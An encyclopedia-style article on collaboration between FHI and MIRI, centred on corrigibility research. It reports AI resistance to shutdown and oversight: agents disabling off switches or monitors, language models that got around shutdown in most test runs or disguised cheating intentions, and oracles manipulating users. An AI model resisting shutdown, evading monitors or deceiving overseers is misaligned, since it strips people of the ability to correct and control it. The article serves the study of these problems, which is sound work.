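# The Future of Humanity Institute's technical AI safety group and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

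## The two institutes, their shared people and their joint events

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a University of Oxford institute that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. From about 2011 a few researchers at FHI took up technical AI safety, the study of how to design AI systems that do what their makers want and let their makers correct them when they don't. Few people worked on that question at the time, and MIRI was the Oxford group's closest early partner. The group had no fixed membership. Its people moved between the two institutes, other universities and, later, companies.

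Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. James Martin, a futurist whose gift also created the Oxford Martin School, provided the first funding, and the institute was at first meant to last three years. Anders Sandberg joined in 2006. His history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. They had to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on subjects they thought less important, to keep their funding. Faculty from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. The first big project was on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI was one risk among several.

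Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first wanted to speed up AI, but came to think that a superintelligent machine could endanger humanity, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger. It was not part of a university and relied largely on donations. It spent most of its first twelve years building a following through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, announced a turn to research in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The institute had sold the Summit to Singularity University, and most of the proceeds would go into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for AI that is safe and good for people. The institute took its present name the next month. In MIRI's *January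 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser reported more peer-reviewed publications for 2012 than for all earlier years combined, including some that had slipped into 2013. He also asked readers for the last $22,000 of a $115,000 fundraising target.

The two institutes were about the same size financially. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts each at about $1 million a year. The comparison is rough because the FHI figure is a budget for 2013 and the MIRI figure is revenue for 2014 ($1,237,557). FHI also had to divide its budget among all large threats to humanity, while MIRI spent only on AI, and its research relied more on formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning did.

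### From a blog to a conference, 2006 to 2012

The contacts between the two institutes began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality that the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, started in November 2006 with FHI's support. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists Bostrom and Sandberg from Oxford among the early contributors, along with Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, who later joined MIRI's staff. LessWrong grew out of this blog in February 2009. MIRI counted it among its own programmes, and FHI sponsored it, although FHI people wrote little for it.

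In 2008 Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks, and he wrote a chapter on AI for the book of that name, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Bostrom and Yudkowsky then wrote a philosophical chapter together, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", for a Cambridge handbook. Sandberg dates it to 2011 and cites it on whether digital minds have moral status. The institutes' technical collaboration came later, through people other than the two founders.

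Researchers at the two institutes published little of their early exchange. Under the LessWrong post *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, a commenter who knew MIRI's work from the inside wrote loosely of "thousands upon thousands of hours" of dialogue between them and a few others, almost all of it unpublished. The commenter added that Shulman had just spent two weeks in Oxford, working with FHI people on strategy almost every day. "Racing to the precipice", by Bostrom, Shulman and FHI's Stuart Armstrong, was one published product of this line of work, and is listed first among the 2013 reports in a LessWrong link dump of FHI technical reports. It models competing AI projects that trade safety for speed, and shows that a winner-takes-all contest can push the competitors to rush.

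By then FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers, Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Armstrong came from mathematics and computational biochemistry, where he had designed methods for screening medicinal compounds, and he had written a technical report for FHI in 2010. At the 2012 Singularity Summit, the moderator introduced him as FHI's James Martin research fellow and listed formal decision theory and the risks of AI among his subjects (transcript of Armstrong 2012, *How We're Predicting AI*). Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). A study group at the institute discussed the drafts.

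Posts of this kind were short and came with university conditions. FHI advertised two in early 2012. One, in the Logic List's *Postdoctoral fellowship* notice, lasted at most eight months and covered the foundations and future of AI. The other, which Sandberg (2012) forwarded to the Extropy mailing list, was a three-year post on machine superintelligence that paid £29,099 to £39,107 a year. It was part of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom also directed. FHI once listed Dewey under that programme and other colleagues under FHI itself, a sign that the boundary between the two was loose.

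In December 2012 both institutes took part in a week of meetings in Oxford. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* event page, the fifth annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability) met there, and FHI followed it with a conference on the impacts and risks of such systems at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* lists the organisers as Armstrong, Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Vincent Müller. MIRI, still under its old name, gave a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe designs or goals for such a system. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison won, and MIRI made him a research associate at about the same time. Shulman spoke on whether untrustworthy emulations of human brains could help to make trustworthy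 ones.

### The workshops, 2013 to 2015

MIRI turned to research by holding workshops, most of them a few days to a week long, at which a small group of mathematicians worked on problems in logic and probability. A recurring problem came from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. If an AI that reasons inside such a system is to build a successor that follows the same rules, it cannot prove in general that what the successor proves will be true, so its rules give it no grounds for trusting the successor.

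The first workshop, in Berkeley in November 2012, had four participants, none from Oxford. They found that assigning probabilities to statements, instead of marking them true or false, avoids many old paradoxes of self-reference, and they hoped that a similar approach would get around Löb's theorem. The second workshop ran from 3 to 24 April 2013. MIRI announced eight additional participants for the first nine days, including Armstrong and Dewey, but this does not prove that they came. The archive in MIRI's *Research Workshops* does not settle the matter, because it lists the same eight names for April and July 2013, apparently by mistake, and neither Armstrong nor Dewey is among them. The April workshop led to a paper on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. In the paper, the players are computer programs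 that can read each other's code, and they can cooperate by proving things about what the other will do.

MIRI held its first Oxford workshop from 23 to 29 November 2013, and the archive and the advance list give the same names for it. The eleven participants included Armstrong, Dewey, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician then at the University of Bristol who later joined MIRI. Jan Leike, who would join FHI in 2016, came from the University of Freiburg. The group worked on agents that reason about themselves and on the problem of logical omniscience. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. No real reasoner does, so it needs a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The next workshop, in Berkeley that December, drew on some of the results.

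FHI also hosted a workshop under MIRI's "MIRIx" label to work out which problems technical AI safety research should take up and in what order. An undated FHI notice lists eight people. Katja Grace came from MIRI and Paul Christiano from Berkeley, while the Oxford side included Dewey, Bostrom, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism. At this meeting people from FHI had a say in what a technical programme should contain, whereas at the logic workshops they had joined a programme that MIRI had already chosen.

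In 2015 MIRI ran six introductory workshops for researchers who were new to its problems. The last, held in Berkeley from 28 to 30 August, was on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Owain Evans came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ben Levinstein from Oxford; Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Nate Soares attended for MIRI. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Evans at an FHI seminar in May 2012, but he became a research fellow there only later. Levinstein worked with FHI until the summer of 2016 and wrote a paper on decision theory with Soares. Leike, by then at the Australian National University, had attended the June workshop in Berkeley on the same subject. Evans, Levinstein and Leike all did technical or philosophical work for FHI in 2016.

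MIRI staff also travelled to the UK in late 2015, where they spent a week with FHI discussing and sharing research, and the MIRI researcher Andrew Critch led a seminar on long-term AI safety. This account comes from MIRI's December 2015 newsletter, which was republished on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2015), a Boston nonprofit concerned with similar risks.

### The visits and the colloquium of 2016

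The record is fullest for 2016. In May, ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford for "The Control Problem in AI", a week-long workshop at FHI, according to FHI's annual review. MIRI's June newsletter, on the Future of Life Institute's site (2016), mentions a visit to FHI to discuss new results on logical uncertainty and a new machine learning research programme.

The two institutes then held a meeting together at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, with a different audience from the logicians of 2013. The Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI lasted 22 days, from 27 May to 17 June. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports over 50 attendees from 25 institutions, 17 talks and four weekend workshops. Admission was free and people came for the parts that interested them, so about fifteen attended on an average day. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook,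 gave the opening talk, and other speakers came from IBM, Stanford, Cornell and Oregon State.

Each week had its own theme, according to the programme in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. The first week covered transparency, or how people can understand what goes on inside an AI system, and the second covered systems that fail in ways their makers can notice and correct. The third was about preference specification, the difficulty of telling a machine what one really wants, and its workshop drew the most interest. The last was about agents that have to interact with one another. Armstrong spoke on 16 June about AI designed to have little effect on the world and other approaches to safety that do not require a full account of human values. Leike spoke about the theory of agents that learn in unknown environments.

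Participants including Armstrong and Evans also helped make test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of practice tasks for learning systems, on topics such as whether an agent lets people interrupt it. Leike and Tom Everitt led work on games in which a machine must infer the goal it is supposed to serve. MIRI's recap lists Leike at the Australian National University, but its programme lists him at FHI. FHI hired him that year, and he moved to the company DeepMind before the year ended but remained an FHI research associate.

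MIRI judged that the colloquium had served its purpose and started some new collaborations, but did not name them. Attendees wanted more structure, and MIRI decided to make later events shorter and more focused. A more definite result that year was a paper that Leike wrote with Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. When two players try to learn each other's strategy from experience, each must start by giving some probability to what the other will in fact do. Finding a class of strategies for which this holds had long been an open problem in game theory. The paper, presented at a machine learning conference that summer, gave a formal solution.

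By then DeepMind was also a technical partner of FHI, and the two met more often than FHI and MIRI did. According to FHI, its researchers met DeepMind's every week and held a joint seminar with them every month. FHI's contact with MIRI consisted of long visits, months apart.

### A book, a data set and a double affiliation

The institutes also used each other's writers. MIRI commissioned Armstrong, an Oxford academic, to write a short popular introduction, *Smarter Than Us* (2014), and published it as an ebook. According to MIRI's *New eBook* announcement, the book argues that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent species, not the strongest or fastest, and that they will give up that control if they build more intelligent machines. The commission suited both institutes because MIRI wanted readers and FHI had always counted public outreach as part of its work.

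The work on predictions was a closer collaboration, but it went wrong. MIRI researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, dating from the 1950s onwards. In 2012, Armstrong and MIRI's Kaj Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, to test two common beliefs about such predictions. The data did not support the first, that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, reported support for the second, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, because many predictions fell in that range, whether made in the 1950s or the 2000s. Experts seemed to do no better than anyone else.

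In 2016 AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI funded, published a post titled "Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012". MIRI has since added a note above its original announcement saying that the findings rest on an error in the data set. The study is therefore not a sound source for the 15-to-25-year cluster or the verdict on experts. Muehlhauser's newsletter also drew practical advice from the study, to be much less certain about dates in either direction. That advice has separate support in an earlier MIRI paper, so the error does not invalidate it.

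Armstrong and Sotala also wrote a companion study of famous single predictions, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator and later the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. FHI's 2015 listing places the paper in the proceedings of the Oxford conference of December 2012, and MIRI called it a collaboration between the two institutes. It reappeared around the turn of 2016 in the anthology *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, alongside a chapter by Dewey.

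By the middle of 2016 Armstrong belonged to both institutes. In the June newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's site, MIRI introduced him as "of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI" when it announced his paper with DeepMind's Laurent Orseau on agents that people can safely interrupt. FHI's annual review for the same year lists him only as an FHI research fellow, on a fellowship endowed by the investor Alexander Tamas. The newsletter includes neither his title at MIRI nor any information about pay. MIRI did have research associates who worked elsewhere, such as Mihály Barasz, who had a job at Google when MIRI announced him as an associate in 2012. A similar arrangement would fit Armstrong, whose Oxford fellowship continued, but the newsletter does not confirm that he had one.

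## The 2015 corrigibility paper and the Oxford idea behind it

In 2015, MIRI and FHI researchers published a joint paper about off switches. Its central idea came from a technical report that Armstrong had written for FHI in 2010. His 2016 paper on interruption grew out of the same report.

All three deal with a problem with agents that maximise a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can on average. Such an agent usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever its goal, even if nobody programmed in a wish to survive. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it's dead. The robot also has a reason to resist a change of goal, because if it switched to tea it would bring less coffee, which its present utility function counts as a loss. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out this argument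 in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012.

### Armstrong's report of 2010

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person ready to set off explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint that it was turning against people. The explosives alone offer little protection, because a very capable AI would first take control of them, or of the person. Armstrong proposed leaving the AI's goals as they were, except that it would value the explosion and the absence of an explosion equally. Such an AI might still turn against people, but it would probably not take control of the explosives first, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. People could then destroy it.

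Programmers could try to set the value of destruction by hand, but for that they would have to know what the AI stood to gain by defecting, and if they knew that, they could simply make defection worthless. Armstrong's method avoids this. It ties the explosives to a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, where X = 1 almost certainly sets them off and X = 0 does not. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to X. Let U₁ be the average utility of those in which X comes out as 1, and U₀ the average of those in which it comes out as 0. The new utility function is the same as the old one, *u*, except in worlds where X = 1. There it is

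*u* − U₁ + U₀.

The subtraction removes what the AI would expect after the explosion, and the addition puts in what it would have expected without one. Armstrong proved that, up to the moment of X, the AI makes the same decisions however likely the explosion is. The programmers need access to *u* but don't have to understand it.

Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed. If the AI learned beforehand that X = 0 was impossible, the correction would involve dividing zero by zero. He expected an AI that rewrites itself to keep the correction in most circumstances, but warned that it might undermine the correction's purpose in another way, for instance by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

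### The joint paper and its five requirements

MIRI supported the research and released the joint paper in October 2014. It appeared in the proceedings of a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) credits it to Armstrong of FHI and to MIRI's "Friendly AI research team" of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, attribute the indifference technique to Armstrong and describe their own formula as a variation on it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), likewise say that Armstrong proposed the compensating reward and that the joint paper applied it to a large class of agents. *Corrigibility* does not say who wrote the proofs or found the faults. The word "corrigible" came from Robert Miles, later known for his videos on AI safety, who suggested it in an online discussion in May 2014.

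A corrigible agent, in the paper's sense, cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, although a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Soares and colleagues first rejected two easy ways to build such an agent. The first was to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent whose goal is the inner satisfaction of all humans could be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more and want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The second was to add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, which Soares and colleagues compared to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The agent would still have a reason to look for tricks that the penalties don't cover.

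They then reduced the problem to a single button and listed what a utility function would have to achieve:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds subordinate or successor agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

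Giving an agent a fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. "Corrigibility" proves that if the reward is too low, the agent will give up some reward to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to get the button pressed. The second case may be more dangerous, since an agent that can't reach the button could do harm on purpose so that people press it. Even a reward that starts out exactly right may become too low, for example if the agent wins the lottery and has more to lose by shutting down.

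The paper therefore recalculates the reward for each action. Write U_N for the normal utility, U_S for a utility that rewards shutting down, and *a* for the agent's first action. The agent maximises

U_N, if nobody presses the button;

U_S + f(*a*), if someone does,

where f(*a*) = (expected U_N given no press) − (expected U_S given a press).

The term f(*a*) adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so its expected utility is the same either way.

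For example, an agent might value normal work at 10 and shutdown at 0, with a one-half chance that someone presses the button and a penalty of 1 for disabling it.

| | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Compensation of 10 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Compensation stops the agent from disabling the button. But suppose the button will break unless the agent does upkeep that reduces the value of its normal work from 10 to 9.9. The compensation would also fall to 9.9, so the agent expects 9.9 if it maintains the button and 10 if it lets the button break. It will therefore not give up even 0.1 to keep the button working.

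### How the design fails

Soares and colleagues proved that last result in general form, showing that the agent will make no sacrifice, however small, to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. Their example is an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop on command takes any extra effort, the agent won't make that effort, even if U_S gives a severe penalty for machines that keep running, because the compensation cancels the penalty. The agent thus completely fails requirement 4, on successors. Soares and colleagues thought this fault hard to repair because it comes from the balancing that makes indifference work. According to them, Armstrong's own version avoids the fault but leads the agent to act as if it held false beliefs and so to take bad gambles.

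Another failure involves a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays untouched only after heads, so normal utility *given no press* is 10, and the agent also gets 10 in compensation after tails. It therefore expects 10 from building the arm, and builds it. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, a phrase the philosopher David Lewis had used to criticise evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes. The agent acts as though arranging a shutdown after bad luck prevented the bad luck. By the same logic, it would remove an existing arm that pressed the button after heads. Requirements 2 and 3 therefore hold against simple bribes and sabotage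 but not in general.

The design meets requirement 1, and in a sense requirement 5, because until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like a normal agent that is certain nobody will. That certainty also causes its trouble with the coin. Soares and colleagues thought that reasoning about what an action causes, instead of what it is evidence for, might solve the coin problem. They saw a conflict between requirements 4 and 5, because it is unclear how much normal work an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors obedient. They also could not say what U_S should contain. An agent halfway through constructing a building can't safely abandon every machine at once, and if it has to take the building down first, parts of the agent must keep running for days. They concluded that the problem was "wide-open" and that a solution might have to give up utility maximisation altogether.

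### Agents that learn from interruptions

Many practical systems use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error from rewards instead of starting with a complete utility function. People may need to interrupt them many times while they learn. Orseau and Armstrong described a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. The robot learns that going out often earns nothing, so it stays inside, although its owners want the boxes brought in.

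Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. A learning agent is "safely interruptible" if, after any number of interruptions, it eventually acts as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. Interruptions must sometimes fail at first so that the agent can explore enough to learn, but their chance of success rises towards certainty.

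Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, rates an action by its reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. Forcing the robot to do something else next doesn't change that rating, and Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the estimated value of the next action the agent actually takes. Forced actions therefore lower its estimates, and it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change fixes this. During an interruption, Sarsa must update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

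One of their proofs uses a small world to show how such avoidance arises. An agent can collect a reward of 0.9 per step in a safe place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on a route where people can. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 in total and the safe place 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays in the safe place.

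Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It is a limited answer to the 2015 paper, because they assumed that the programmers had specified the reward correctly, while Soares and colleagues wanted protection in case the goal was wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that utility indifference is about people changing an agent's goals, while interruptibility is about people overriding its day-to-day behaviour. Interruptibility secures requirement 1 by force and removes the learned incentives to violate requirements 2 and 3, but it does not address requirement 4. Orseau and Armstrong also left open how to handle an interruption that the agent knows about in advance and ought to prepare for, such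 as one at two o'clock every night.

### The off-switch game and Carey's reply

A group at Berkeley that included Russell returned to the idea of uncertainty that the 2015 paper had rejected. In their "off-switch game" of 2017, a robot tries to serve a person's interests without knowing exactly what they are. If the person reaches for the switch, that is evidence that carrying on would be bad, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch working. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this requires the robot's uncertainty to be well calibrated and the person to decide rationally enough for the decision to be informative.

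In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considered programmer mistakes in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds, depending on what the person wants. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus for a minus, and the AI values the risky action at 54 when its true value is −50. It then takes that action whatever the person tells it, and even a shutdown instruction gives it no reason to stop. The AI therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 across all games, while the most it can gain in any game is 2.

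If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can gain 0.9 on average, but this gain disappears if the AI can find a route that avoids the button. Carey also tried a simple form of Armstrong's compensation. It worked when avoiding the button left the AI slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the AI slightly better off, for instance because the AI could reuse the button's parts. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on one small module, simple enough to verify, rather than on the whole system being free of errors. This is a strong objection to relying on the off-switch result alone, since people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. The Berkeley theorem is still valid, because Carey's cases break its assumptions.

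A note on Carey's paper records MIRI's support. Six years later, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) listed Carey at Oxford's Department of Statistics and Tom Everitt at DeepMind. Neither paper mentions a post at FHI, so they don't establish that Carey moved there from MIRI.

Carey and Everitt compared the earlier proposals in one formal model and found that none guaranteed proper control. The best of the indifference methods came from MIRI's Jessica Taylor, who in 2016 had designed an agent that plans both for being told to shut down and for not being told, but ignores its own influence over which happens. This agent has a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building disobedient successors, which fixes the fault in requirement 4, but it still has no reason to keep people properly informed.

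Carey and Everitt's own standard, "shutdown instructability", sets three conditions. The agent obeys a shutdown order, it makes sure that the person asks for shutdown whenever that would be better, and it never makes itself so indispensable that switching it off does harm. They proved that such an agent does people no harm on average. The standard covers requirement 1 and, because shutdown must include any subordinate agents, requirement 4. It also rules out threats and deception to escape shutdown, the main subject of requirement 2. It does not impose requirement 3, since the agent may shut down more often than necessary. Requirement 5 is covered only by an algorithm they add, which maximises a task reward subject to the three conditions. Two of those conditions refer to the person's true interests, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that programmers who could specify those interests would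 have much less need of a shutdown order.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Rubi Hudson, of the University of Toronto, claims to meet most of the original list in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025, revised August 2026). The paper starts with an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A nearby button disables such requests. If the programmers forbid the agent to refuse requests, it detours to the button. If they reward shutdown, it lingers to trigger a request.

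Hudson's solution first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so the detour only wastes time. It then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal *if the agent refused*, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent looks only at this immediate score, not at later rewards. Its best choice is then to go straight to the target and accept a request if one comes.

Hudson says the method meets requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5, with no loss of performance as long as nobody sends a request. An extension covers requirement 4 by penalising actions that create disobedient agents, but it assumes that the programmers already have a list of those actions. The method meets requirement 2 only if disrupting the channel for requests leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, so the guarantee doesn't cover Carey's AI, which makes a small profit from the button's parts.

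Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using instructions rather than retraining. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected the intention to cheat. When they knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal in their instructions, they did so 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none. They still cheated in about nine cases out of ten, which fits the design, because it makes an agent accept correction but does not improve its underlying goal.

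At MIRI, Max Harms has instead dropped requirement 5. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI whose overriding objective is to help chosen people guide, correct and control it, leaving no separate goal to compete with the off switch. In *0. CAST*, Harms names Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, among the main influences on the idea. The proposal aims to meet requirements 1 to 4, but nobody has proved that it meets any of them. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms told Robert Wiblin that essentially no experiments had followed, and called the plan extremely dangerous, though perhaps better than the alternatives if companies press ahead. Harms has also abandoned the mathematical measure of human power first proposed as the AI's target, because an AI that maximised it could have had reason to ruin the world.

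Some later definitions of the problem leave out successors. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley defined it as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses nearly the same three conditions. A solution to either version would meet requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5 but could still leave the building-site machines running. Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance and does not fully ensure corrigibility.

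Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as hard as the 2015 paper suggests. He points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for what people want. The general argument therefore can't show, without further assumptions, that an agent would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to catastrophe. Thorstad is also unconvinced by the main experiment on the question, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind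 later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

So confusion about the instructions explains at least part of the behaviour, and we can learn little about catastrophes from a maths quiz. But the results show that capable models can fail requirements 1 and 2 even when nobody has given them a goal of survival. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) offers a broader test that replays recorded tasks and inserts a shutdown request at different points. The test can use new tasks, so models are less likely to have seen it in their training data.

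## Oracle AI and decision theory in the work of both groups

Work on off switches assumes an AI that acts in the world. An oracle AI is meant to limit the danger by only answering questions and leaving people to act. The LessWrong entry *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name. He and his FHI colleagues thought the idea was promising, while Yudkowsky at MIRI doubted that it would save much work. Later versions of the proposal raised a question in decision theory, a field in which both groups were already working.

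### Why an oracle looks safer

In "Re: Passive AI", a message to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, Bostrom (2005) thought it easier to specify the goal of answering questions, within simple limits on what the machine may change, than the goal of remaking the world according to "humanity's extrapolated volition". That was Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Bostrom's example was a machine that has five seconds, certain circuits and certain sources of information, and must then print its best answer on ten pages. People could ask it for cancer drugs or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI safely.

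Bostrom was replying to Michael Wilson, who agreed that an oracle would be much easier to build than Yudkowsky's designs. But Wilson thought it "hopelessly naive" to let the public use one, because somebody would soon ask it how to build an AI for selfish ends. Bostrom answered that every approach raises the question of who controls the first such machine, and added that he had no settled opinion on oracles.

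*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines oracle AI in detail. An oracle's flawed answer does nothing until a person acts on it, whereas an agent with a flawed goal affects the world directly. People can also compare an oracle's answers to related questions and reset it between them. But an oracle can still influence the world through anyone who reads its answers, and one that understood people very well could manipulate them. The paper identifies weaknesses in both physical barriers and methods of shaping the machine's goals. Barriers do little to prevent persuasion, so the machine's goals matter even if the barriers hold.

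Accuracy is also hard to define. A useful answer has to leave out most of the truth, so the oracle must judge what the questioner needs to know. An oracle whose goal is to give the most accurate answer possible also has a reason to take over more computers. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

Armstrong nevertheless wanted to build an oracle before a friendly AI. In his LessWrong post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* and the discussion below it, he pointed out that Hitler and Gandhi could both tell an AI to stay in the box and answer accurately, although they would want very different things from an AI that ran the world. The instruction therefore doesn't require settling what is good. He saw little chance of solving the whole problem of friendly AI in time, and thought it more plausible to build a safe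 oracle and design the friendly AI with its help.

One commenter objected with the example of a manufacturer who asks an oracle how to make paperclips. The oracle gives him the design of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. When he asks for a method he would be willing to use, the oracle gives him the same design in a form that looks harmless. The commenter argued that ruling out such answers requires having already solved most of the friendly AI problem.

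### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, had already disputed the belief that an oracle needs no goals. To find a good answer, a machine has to decide what to look up, which methods to try and perhaps how to improve its own code. It therefore needs at least the goal of answering questions, and a powerful search for ways to meet that goal can go wrong. For example, the machine might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions.

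He also considered ordering the oracle to have no effect on the world except through its answers. No physical machine can obey this order, because even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects slightly, and in a chaotic world tiny differences grow into large ones. If the programmers give every outside effect a value of minus infinity, then every option is infinitely bad and the machine can no longer use its goal to choose between them. A workable rule would have to separate the effects that matter from those that don't, which is a large part of the original problem.

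In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed a more passive program that would absorb data into a huge probability distribution for people to inspect. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the program searched through all possible prediction methods and the best one contained a self-improving AI. Legg agreed that this could be a problem for an open-ended search, but he had a much simpler program in mind. He granted that it might fall short of what Yudkowsky meant by an oracle.

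Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell reopened the argument in 2012, when he criticised MIRI for neglecting "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky replied, with help from Muehlhauser and Shulman, that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not a program. A more exact instruction might be to choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth, which already involves modelling the user and choosing words for their effect. Eric Drexler later made a broader case at FHI for AI as a set of limited services.

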